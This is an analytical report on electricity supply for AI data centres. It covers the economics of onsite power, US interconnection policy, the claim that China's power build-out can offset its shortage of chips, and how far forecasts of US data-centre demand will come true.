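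The same method can be used to estimate the value of reliability. One H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1 kWh per hour, so each kWh supports about $2.40 of computing. Raising availability from 90% to 99% of hours saves 9% of that, or roughly 20 cents per kWh. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves only about 2 cents, which is less than the extra panels and batteries cost at any location. Stopping at 99% makes sense for training, which can pause and resume, but a company serving users around the clock would probably pay for more reliability.

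### An example of paying more to open sooner

The 100,000 chips and their servers draw an average of 91 MW. With cooling, the site uses about 100 MW, or 876 million kWh a year.

- Rental value of the chips: 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion a year
- Solar and batteries in West Texas at 27 cents per kWh: $237 million a year
- Grid power at 6 cents per kWh: $53 million a year

At 27 cents per kWh, the expensive power costs an extra $184 million a year. If a developer could rent generators at that price for a year while waiting for a grid connection, it would pay $237 million for electricity and gain $2.1 billion of computing. Even at $1 per kWh, the power would cost less than half of what the chips could earn.

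The choice is harder if the developer has to build a plant that lasts 25 years. Paying an extra $184 million a year over that period costs about $2.1 billion in present value at a 7% discount rate, which is as much as the chips could earn in one extra year of operation. Opening one year sooner would therefore roughly break even, while opening two or three years sooner would leave the developer well ahead.

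However, both calculations assume that the developer has already bought the chips and that they are sitting idle. A developer who expects a delay can order them later. At the IEA's cost for cutting-edge data centres, a 131 MW site costs $5.2–6.6 billion, or about $1.2 billion a year over five years. If the developer can postpone that spending, the year gained is worth only about $0.7 billion after paying for the chips, the building and the expensive power, which is enough to justify one year of costly electricity but not 25.

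Newkirk and colleagues argue that $2.40 is more likely too low than too high for a company training its own leading models, since falling behind a rival can cost more than the rent on the chips. For a company that rents out chips, the market price matters more, and it can fall. At half the locations, the grid would be a better choice than solar if the price fell below $1.61.

### How far can the study's results be trusted?

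The comparison understates the cost of grid power because it leaves out upgrades that ordinary electricity rates don't cover. The waiting times are less certain because they come from power plants, which go through a different process from data centres. A developer who finds a site with spare grid capacity, or accepts a flexible connection, could start much sooner than the study assumes.

Its four-year estimate for gas may also be too short for a new customer. If the turbine takes five to seven years to arrive, as Crosier and colleagues report, the plant would take six to eight. But a developer with a reserved turbine might need only three years.

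Solar has its own risks. The study treats land as easy to acquire, but a solar farm that averages a quarter of its capacity would need 400 MW of panels to average 100 MW, even without any allowance for cloudy weeks. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, those panels would take up about 1,700 acres. Some of the protective equipment for large direct-current systems also isn't commercially available yet. Crosier and colleagues agree that renewables are the fastest way to add capacity, but they warn that permits, politics and local opposition can delay them for years. A solar project that takes four years instead of two loses most of its advantage.

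The results strongly support valuing speed, but give weaker support for taking data centres off the grid permanently. Many developers could do better by using onsite power for the first few years, then keeping it as backup once they connect to the grid.

### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, regulates electricity transmission between states. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for data centres and other large users. The Trump administration's energy secretary had asked it to consider a nationwide rule, but FERC decided that the regions were too different for a single approach. The order does not cover Texas's main grid, because that grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

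FERC's orders cover faster studies, clearer transmission costs, sites beside power plants, and services for users that can reduce their demand. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) gives the example of a power plant whose operator promises to produce no more than a neighbouring data centre uses. The plant would strain the grid less, so fewer grid upgrades should be needed.

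FERC's orders started a process in which grid operators make proposals and FERC decides whether to accept them. *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (Foley, 2026) notes that the orders did not change any rules by themselves. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. Grid operators can more easily offer data centres a flexible service than require them to take it.

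PJM filed a new proposal on November 16, 2026. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), the proposal would have PJM study power plants and large users together and would cut the interconnection process from two years to one. Developers would have to put up money sooner and show sooner that they are ready to build, which should remove some speculative projects. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

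Some large customers oppose the plan. Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that it would slow down both power plants and customer connections. Combining the studies removes duplicate work, but a problem with one large project could then hold up many others. Even if PJM meets its one-year target, the new process won't shorten the wait for transformers or the time it takes to build a line.

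Other federal policies slow new supply. The administration is phasing out tax credits for renewables, and the IEA has lowered its forecast for new American wind and solar as a result. Without the credits, developers have less reason to build projects they could finish in about two years, just as the wait for gas turbines has grown.

### States and local opposition

States regulate the utilities that serve most data centres, and many have begun to set special terms for these customers. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes the spread of "large-load tariffs", separate rates and contract conditions for very large users. These can require a customer to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, which protects other customers if a project fails. PJM's new proposal would show states which transmission costs come from data centres, so they can decide who pays.

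Local governments usually control zoning, so they can refuse a project, attach conditions such as noise limits, or declare a moratorium, which stops new approvals for a set period. Even a one-year moratorium can be expensive for a developer who has already bought the chips.

Developers who build their own power plants to avoid the grid queue can face new objections. Neighbours who might accept a data centre may not want the noise and air pollution of a gas plant beside it, and a large solar farm takes up far more land. A developer can look for somewhere with less opposition, but would then need new land, new permits and usually a new connection request.

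Rising electricity bills have made data centres an issue well beyond the towns that host them. Household power bills rose by 20% in parts of New Jersey, and Crosier and colleagues note that both candidates for governor in 2025 put electricity costs at the centre of their campaigns. A report for Virginia's legislature found that data-centre growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

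After the November 2026 midterm elections, Siemens Energy's executives said they did not expect the results to slow turbine orders for data centres (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). However, turbine orders are a poor guide to local politics, because buyers reserve turbines years before they need them and can often use them at another site if one town rejects the project.

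## Can abundant electricity make up for China's shortage of advanced chips?

Abundant electricity can't currently make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. China could power many times more AI chips than it can make or buy, so extra electricity would add very little to its computing capacity. In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its output most. China's electricity would become a real advantage if the United States dropped its export controls, or if Chinese factories could make far more chips.

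### The "electron gap" argument

OpenAI uses the phrase "electron gap" for China's lead in building electricity supply. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. The country with the most computing capacity will lead in AI.
2. Electricity limits how much computing capacity a country can have.
3. China is adding electricity much faster than the United States.
4. China will therefore catch up in AI, or overtake the United States.

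OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) points out that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of all American capacity. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, put American additions at 51 GW in a letter to the White House's science office and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. OpenAI also wants faster permits, government loans for transmission lines, a strategic reserve of copper and other materials, and tax credits for AI data centres and the factories that supply them. The company stands to benefit from these policies because it plans to use many gigawatts itself.

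Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that chip production would soon exceed what the industry could "turn on", according to Fortune (2026). He blamed high American tariffs for making solar power artificially expensive. *Tesla CEO reveals China's AI edge*, by Liang and Chen, reports that Musk predicts China will far surpass other countries in AI computing.

Goldman Sachs analysts make a more cautious version of this argument. They expect China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. Samantha Dart, who co-heads the bank's commodities research, expects almost all American grids to lack critical spare capacity by then. Dart said China may eventually pull ahead unless the United States adds more capacity (Carrier Management, 2026).

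The claim that computing capacity matters is well supported. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model in which a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold if computing stays the same, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. National totals can mislead, though, because a single company or project trains each AI model. The essay estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%. If China put two-thirds of its share into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world total, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company.

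China also adds supply much faster, even though 83% of its 2024 additions were wind and solar, according to Delaware Valley Journal.

New power plants would help China catch up only if it had chips waiting for power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that electricity limits China's capacity too.

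### How much power would the chips need?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its chips would provide only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW for 384 chips, or 1.46 kW each. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips draw that much:

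- Huawei's actual output needs 1.5 million × 1.46 kW = 2.2 GW
- Matching Nvidia's output would need 2.2 GW × (23 million ÷ 880,000) = 57 GW

With a PUE of 1.2, the totals are 2.6 GW and nearly 70 GW, or about 23 TWh and 600 TWh a year.

The power plants China added in 2025, most of them solar and wind farms, should produce about 1,040 TWh a year. Huawei's chips would use 2% of that, while a Chinese fleet that matched Nvidia's output would use almost 60%. That fleet would use nearly all the electricity from the plants added in 2026 if construction stays at its slower pace, and the rest of the economy needs new supply too. China could still probably power the fleet for a year or two by running existing coal plants for more hours.

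The 57 GW figure depends heavily on which Huawei system's efficiency is used. The CloudMatrix's 16-bit rating gives 42 GW, while the newer Atlas 950 cabinet's 8-bit rating gives 77 GW.

If China tried to keep up with Nvidia's output for long, the inefficiency of its chips would become a problem even with abundant electricity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. At the efficiency of Huawei's 2026 chips, running one year's output would take about 2,600 TWh a year, a quarter of the electricity China generated in 2025.

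### Why more electricity doesn't produce more chips

To match Nvidia in 2026, Huawei would need about 39 million chips, 26 times as many as it will make. Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets its memory shows why it can't simply expand production:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
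| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The estimate for smuggled memory is very uncertain because it is based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Abundant power can help a little, because it lets operators run each chip at full speed. But if extra power made every Huawei chip 20% faster, the company's output of computing power would rise only from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 4.6%.

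### Does cheap electricity decide the price of AI?

Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 chip at roughly $40,000. With its share of the rack, such a chip draws about 2 kW. If it runs all year, lasts five years and pays 8 cents per kWh, the costs are:

- Electricity: 2 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = $1,400 a year
- Chip: $40,000 ÷ 5 = $8,000 a year

Electricity is 15% of the cost of computing, so halving its price would lower that cost by about 7%. The share is smaller if the building, cooling and networks are included. At the IEA's figure of $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, 2 kW of data-centre capacity costs $16,000–20,000 a year when spread over five years, and electricity is only 7–8% of the total.

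Electricity is a larger part of the cost for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which draws about 1.6 kW in its cabinet. This table compares the yearly cost of the chip and its electricity, divided by what the chip can do:

| Chip and electricity price | Per PFLOPS of 4-bit computing | Per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| B300, 8 cents per kWh | $700 | $1,180 |
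| Ascend 950DT, 8 cents | $2,550 | $1,270 |
| Ascend 950DT, 4 cents | $2,270 | $1,140 |
| Ascend 950DT, free electricity | $2,000 | $1,000 |

For work that depends on raw calculation, Huawei's 950DT chip would cost almost three times as much as Nvidia's even with free electricity. For work that depends on memory speed, the two cost about the same, and half-price power would make Huawei's slightly cheaper. Nvidia's better software probably outweighs that small saving, and nobody outside Huawei and its customers knows what the 950DT really costs.

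Cheap power can therefore help Huawei compete for some inference work, but it can't explain large differences in the price of AI. Cheap power matters most for old chips, because once an operator has paid for a chip, electricity is one of the main costs of running it. So a Chinese company has reason to keep using chips that an American company short of power would replace.

### Could American chips sit idle?

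Musk's warning implies that the United States could lose its lead by failing to power its chips. Fortune reported, for example, that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, may sit empty for years for lack of electricity. Goldman Sachs (2026) expected only 50–60% of the American data-centre capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

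But idle chips alone would reduce the computing available to Nvidia's customers to Huawei's level only if 96% of Nvidia's 2026 output went unused. If half went unused, the other half would still provide 13 times as much computing as all of Huawei's chips. A delayed data centre doesn't necessarily leave chips idle either, since the owner can often install them at another site or in another country.

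A power shortage could still deprive the United States of a lot of computing. Nvidia's 2026 chips each draw roughly 2–3.2 kW, including their share of the rack's power, so all of them together need 12–19 GW, or 14–22 GW with cooling and other overhead. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the same share of new Nvidia chips goes there, the country will have to supply about 10–16 GW to run one year's output. That is a lot to add, since all the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

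### Can money solve America's power problem?

Epoch AI's researchers think abundant electricity can probably make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in the group's newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. The main reason, given in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), is that energy costs so little compared with hardware that a company willing to buy the chips will probably pay for the power too.

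A large rise in electricity prices would cause a much smaller percentage rise in the total cost of running a B300. At 27 cents per kWh, the cost of off-grid solar power with batteries in West Texas, the chip's electricity would cost $4,700 a year instead of $1,400. The chip and its electricity together would cost 35% more, or 16–19% more with the building and other equipment included.

American companies are already paying for power from outside the grid. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of onsite power in the first part of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, long reluctant to use onsite gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines.

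Flexible demand could also help. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. They would save the same amount of energy by shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Spare generating capacity also doesn't help a site whose local power line is full.

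Money is more likely to solve a power shortage for one company than for the whole industry. A rich buyer can pay to get a turbine ahead of a utility or a foreign customer, but if every AI company does the same, some will still have to wait for factories to expand. Microsoft's 5 GW is the rated capacity of equipment under contract, much of which has yet to produce electricity. Money can probably keep most American chips running, at a higher cost and with some delay. Morgan Stanley is gloomier, forecasting a shortfall of 44 GW for American data centres within three years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*.

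### Other Chinese chipmakers, imports and rented computing

Several Chinese chip designers besides Huawei are increasing production, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The other companies need the same scarce Chinese memory, so some of their growth will limit Huawei's. A full comparison would also include Nvidia's American rivals, such as Google, which designs its own accelerators.

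Legal imports briefly looked more promising when the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip with the same peak computing speed as the H100 but more memory. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

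Sales then grew quickly. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter. If each chip cost $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips, with as much total computing power as the chips Huawei produces in six weeks. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and left further sales out of its forecast.

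Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) lists prosecutions and arrests but gives no total, arguing that any figure would be false precision. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Even then, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

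Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. This may be their best way to get large amounts of advanced computing, but it doesn't support the electron-gap argument, because a data centre in Malaysia uses Malaysian electricity. The same applies to many of the H200s available to Chinese buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that these buyers were allowed up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

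The United States tightened the rules on renting chips in overseas data centres in November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, so the government can still revise it. How much it reduces Chinese renting will depend on whether officials can check who is using a remote data centre.

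### Will China have enough chips by 2030?

China's memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Chinese factories can provide for Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to about nine times. Nvidia would therefore have nearly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028, counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, but its total output by that measure would still be only 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

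Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold from its level at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, about an eighth to a sixth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Electricity would matter much more at that scale. At the efficiency of Huawei's 2026 chips, each year's production would need another 30–45 GW, not counting cooling. China could plausibly supply that, while a country that builds power plants as slowly as the United States would have to leave many of the chips idle. Even with large numbers of these weak chips running, China would still have much less computing power than Nvidia's customers.

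*Why America Wins* similarly argues that the need for energy comes only after the need for chips, so energy won't hold the United States back in 2027 or 2028. But the paper also says that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI don't come until the 2030s.

### When would each country's limit bind?

Power limits AI growth in the United States when the country can connect less new AI capacity than its share of new chips needs, which is roughly 10–16 GW for Nvidia's 2026 output. If it can connect more than that, chip supply is the limit. The threshold will rise as Nvidia's production grows and as Google and others build more of their own chips. Companies can also face different limits at the same time, since one may have empty buildings while another has chips in storage.

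Chips, rather than electricity, still limit China's AI capacity under current export rules. All the Chinese AI chips made in 2026 need only about 3 GW, including cooling. A lack of power can still delay a data centre in a crowded area such as northern Hebei, but the developer can usually build further west.

| Situation | Main limit in the United States | Main limit in China |
|---|---|---|
| Current export rules, American sites open on time | Chips | Chips |
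| Current export rules, many American sites open late | Power | Chips |
| Unlimited Nvidia sales to China | Chips, or power where sites are late | Money and the global supply of chips |

The electron-gap argument is strongest if Chinese companies can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford. They could then put the chips to use faster than many American buyers. All of Nvidia's 2026 chips would need 14–22 GW, and the power plants China added in 2025 should produce an average of nearly 120 GW. Nvidia's annual output is limited, so each chip sold to China might also mean one fewer for an American data centre.

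Unlimited sales look unlikely for now. Washington is tightening its rules, and Beijing bars foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

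## How much of the forecast American demand for electricity will appear?

American data centres will probably use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and possibly more. Large users, mostly data centres, have requested more than 1,000 GW of grid connections, but perhaps only 5–10% of that will be running by 2030. Other customers could end up paying for lines and power plants meant for sites that never open.

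### Counting chips, projects or requests

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* uses the industry's near-term projections of server shipments as its key input, allowing for supply constraints. The IEA's central forecast has worldwide data-centre use rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity. A year earlier, it forecast 945 TWh for 2030. Spending plans have jumped since then, but the IEA thinks bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

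The IEA expects American electricity demand to grow by more than 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, with data centres contributing about half. Adding that half to data centres' 2025 use gives roughly 435 TWh in 2030. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* reports that the IEA's previous forecast was 425 TWh. Both figures imply growth of about 14% a year, down from 22% in 2025. If the 2025 pace continued, American data centres would use 605 TWh in 2030.

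Chip counts have a big advantage over other methods, because a company that has paid for an expensive chip will almost certainly run it, and in only one place. But they don't show which local grid will have to supply the power, and chip orders don't extend far into the future.

Most other forecasts of American data-centre demand are higher than the IEA's. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) cites a forecast from EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, that data centres will use 9–17% of the country's electricity by 2030. If total use reaches about 4,615 TWh, that is 415–785 TWh, so the IEA's figure is near the bottom of EPRI's range.

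Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, instead add up the worldwide electricity use of six American companies, which they project will rise from 118 TWh in 2024 to 239–295 TWh in 2030. The range largely reflects their assumptions that the companies expand their sites by 15%, 25% or 35%.

A different approach is to count announced projects. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, tracks proposals for sites larger than 100 MW in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Those announced in North America between 2021 and 2025 total 211 GW, but the institute expects only a quarter of planned power to be in active use eventually.

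Connection requests give by far the largest total. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), puts it at more than 1,000 GW. If all of that load ran continuously, it would use twice as much electricity as the whole country does now.

| What the forecaster counts | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server shipments | IEA | about 435 TWh in total in 2030 |
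| Announced projects, with a quarter in use | Uptime Institute | 230–370 TWh of new use in North America, with no date |
| All connection requests | Knuhtsen and colleagues | up to 8,800 TWh of new use, with no date |

The second row uses Uptime's estimate that sites draw 50–80% of their power capacity. This adjustment matters whenever a forecast is in gigawatts. S&P Global reports an estimate that data centres' demand for utility power will reach 82.3 GW in 2026. If sites drew that much continuously, they would use about 720 TWh a year, more than three times the IEA's figure for 2025. The estimate probably measures the power sites could need at their peak rather than their average use.

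### Why forecasts for China differ even more

Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* forecasts that Chinese data centres will use almost three times as much electricity in 2030 as the roughly 280 TWh implied by the IEA's 2025 forecast. Wood Mackenzie has also raised its own forecast sharply, from 479 TWh in *Powering China's data centres* (2025).

Some of the gap comes from different starting points, since China's official figure for 2025 is 170 TWh and the IEA's is 117 TWh. But most of it comes from growth, which is about 19% a year in the IEA's forecast and 35% in Wood Mackenzie's if that forecast starts from the official figure. Applying the IEA's growth rate to the official figure would give only about 400 TWh.

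Wood Mackenzie gives more weight to Chinese government targets, and the IEA to the supply of servers. For Chinese data centres' annual consumption to rise from 170 to 774 TWh, their average load would have to grow by about 14 GW every year. All the Chinese AI chips made in 2026 need only about 3 GW, so China would have to obtain several times as many chips or install an enormous number of ordinary servers. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* forecasts that data centres will use 2.3% of China's electricity in 2030, or roughly 290 TWh. Under current export controls, the lower forecasts look much more plausible.

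### How requests overstate demand

A connection request costs far less than a year's delay, so a developer who wants one campus can apply to three utilities and build wherever power is available first. Each application is genuine, but the national total includes the same campus three times.

Developers also often request larger grid connections than they will need at first, then fill the buildings with servers gradually, according to the IEA. Some applicants have little more than a piece of land. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a glut of early-stage projects whose owners have no financing, no grid study and no equipment on order.

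In Texas, requests to connect to the grid grew from more than 230 GW in January 2026 to more than 410 GW in April, nearly five times the grid's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that "phantom" demand. A state law now requires applicants to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory power cuts in an emergency. Speculative applications have since slowed, although $100,000 is trivial for anyone seriously planning a billion-dollar project.

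Grid operators know they have to discount these numbers. In 2025, the Texas operator forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centres by 2031. In their model of the Texas market, Crosier and colleagues assume growth of 6 GW a year, a compromise between the operator's adjusted figures and the utilities' higher ones.

### What 100 GW of requests might become

This example assumes that each developer applies in two places. The other rates are Uptime's.

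| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | | 100 GW |
| Remove duplicates | Two requests per project | 50 GW |
| Remove projects that nobody builds | Half | 25 GW |
| Remove sites that fall short of their planned power | Half | 12.5 GW |
| Convert capacity to average load | 50–80% | 6–10 GW |

If each project has made two requests, the 100 GW of requests becomes 55–88 TWh a year, an average load of about 6–10 GW. The number of duplicates is the weakest assumption, because utilities don't generally compare their lists. With no duplicates the average load would be 12.5–20 GW, and with three requests per project it would be 4–7 GW.

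Uptime's method may also give too low an estimate, since it counts nothing for a site that opens but falls short of its plan. If those sites reached half of their planned power, the average load in the example would be 9–15 GW. Grid planners can't rely on the average, because they have to build for the hours when the sites draw the most power.

Applying the same steps to all 1,000 GW of American requests gives 60–100 GW of average load, far more than chip-based forecasts for 2030. Many of those projects could not open until the 2030s. Uptime's rates also come from publicly announced projects, which are probably further along than the typical request.

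### How much is under construction?

Satellite images show that companies are building data centres as well as filing applications. The capacity of the AI data centres that the IEA tracks this way more than tripled in 18 months, and IEA slides from June 2026 show 21 large ones under construction in the United States. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) puts the data-centre capacity under construction worldwide at more than 23 GW at the end of September. *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* (Industrial Info Resources) reports that American construction starts were still rising in October.

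How much data-centre capacity would open in 2026 was disputed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), citing the research firm Sightline Climate, reported in February that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, while 5 GW was under way. Sightline also found that a record of nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025. By April, news sites reported that half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

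Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Over six months of such headlines, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it has a reason to criticise Sightline's. But both firms recognise that many announced projects have not begun construction, and they disagree mainly about whether those projects belonged in a 2026 forecast.

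Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports July figures from the research firm Currence of 5 GW under construction and 11 GW with no visible progress. These match Sightline's figures from February, so they may not come from a fresh count. More usefully, Currence also found that in 2025 over a quarter of expected capacity missed its completion date and developers quietly postponed another 10%.

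Currence also found that projects with their own power supply make up fewer than 10% of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity. The IEA's images showed work at only about a fifth of American projects with onsite gas, so much of the doubtful capacity is probably in these few very large proposals.

Only 12% of the giant data-centre projects that Uptime recorded from 2021 to 2024 had their first phases running by January 2026. Another 37% were progressing, 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and developers had formally cancelled 3%. Counts of cancellations therefore miss most of the projects that are not progressing.

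### The "84 of 157 gigawatts" estimate

In June 2026, Phillips told investors in *Wall Street's $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks* that only 84 of 157 announced gigawatts would be built by 2030. He took the figure from a podcast, but it goes back to a March article by Ian McDonald, an analyst at the asset manager Janus Henderson, who drew almost the opposite conclusion.

McDonald's *Data center power* (2026) used AI models to search company reports, utility filings and other public records, and found 259 American projects totalling 157.4 GW. McDonald then looked for signed grid agreements, confirmed onsite power and physical signs of progress such as site work or equipment orders. On that basis, he expected 84.7 GW to be running by 2030, with deliveries peaking at about 25 GW in 2027.

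McDonald blames the 73 GW shortfall on shortages of transformers, fuel, water and skilled labour, and argues that investors should worry about too little capacity, not too much. The article doesn't test whether every site will have paying customers, so it can't rule out a bubble, but the shortfall isn't evidence of one either.

His estimate implies more electricity demand than the IEA's. If 84.7 GW of new capacity draws half its maximum on average, it will use about 370 TWh a year. Adding that to 2025 use gives nearly 600 TWh, minus the electricity used by any older equipment the new sites replace. The growth of about 210 TWh in the IEA's forecast would need only 48 GW of new capacity at the same rate of use. 48 GW and 84.7 GW are about 5% and 8% of the 1,000 GW of requests.

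McDonald's number looks optimistic to me only in its timing: it has 16.7 GW opening in 2026, nearly three times Sightline's record for 2025.

### Late, unwanted or unwelcome

A project waiting for power is different evidence about demand from one that never found a customer. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico has a large company behind it but needs a new gas pipeline. The state refused a route across its land, federal staff opened a full review, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. The campus's demand for electricity is delayed but may still appear.

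In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas. It planned to open the first phase in early 2026 but was still looking for a developer and customers. A year after the announcement, there was no further news. Removing a project like this from a forecast doesn't reduce real demand, because nobody had agreed to use the power.

Ordinary construction problems also cause delays. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 MW in four months. It took ten or eleven months, which is still fast for the industry, partly because suppliers delivered late.

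The best-known cancellation counts measure local opposition, which is a separate problem from a lack of power or customers:

- Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports at least 25 cancelled projects in 2025, with a combined demand of 4.7 GW, up from six projects in 2024.
- Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. This count is much higher partly because it includes delays.
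- Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the halted investment at $64 billion.

Opposition is growing, but a developer who loses one site can often try another. None of these counts shows how many projects failed because no customer wanted them, the number that would matter most in the bubble debate.

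### The forecast that the internet would use half the grid

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could take half of the American grid's output within a decade. Mills had also estimated, in a report for a group with coal-industry backing, that the internet already used 8%.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Jonathan Koomey, checked the calculation and found it overstated the internet's electricity use at least eightfold. Much of the error came from assuming that computers and network equipment drew far more power than they did. The forecast then projected rapid growth from that inflated figure.

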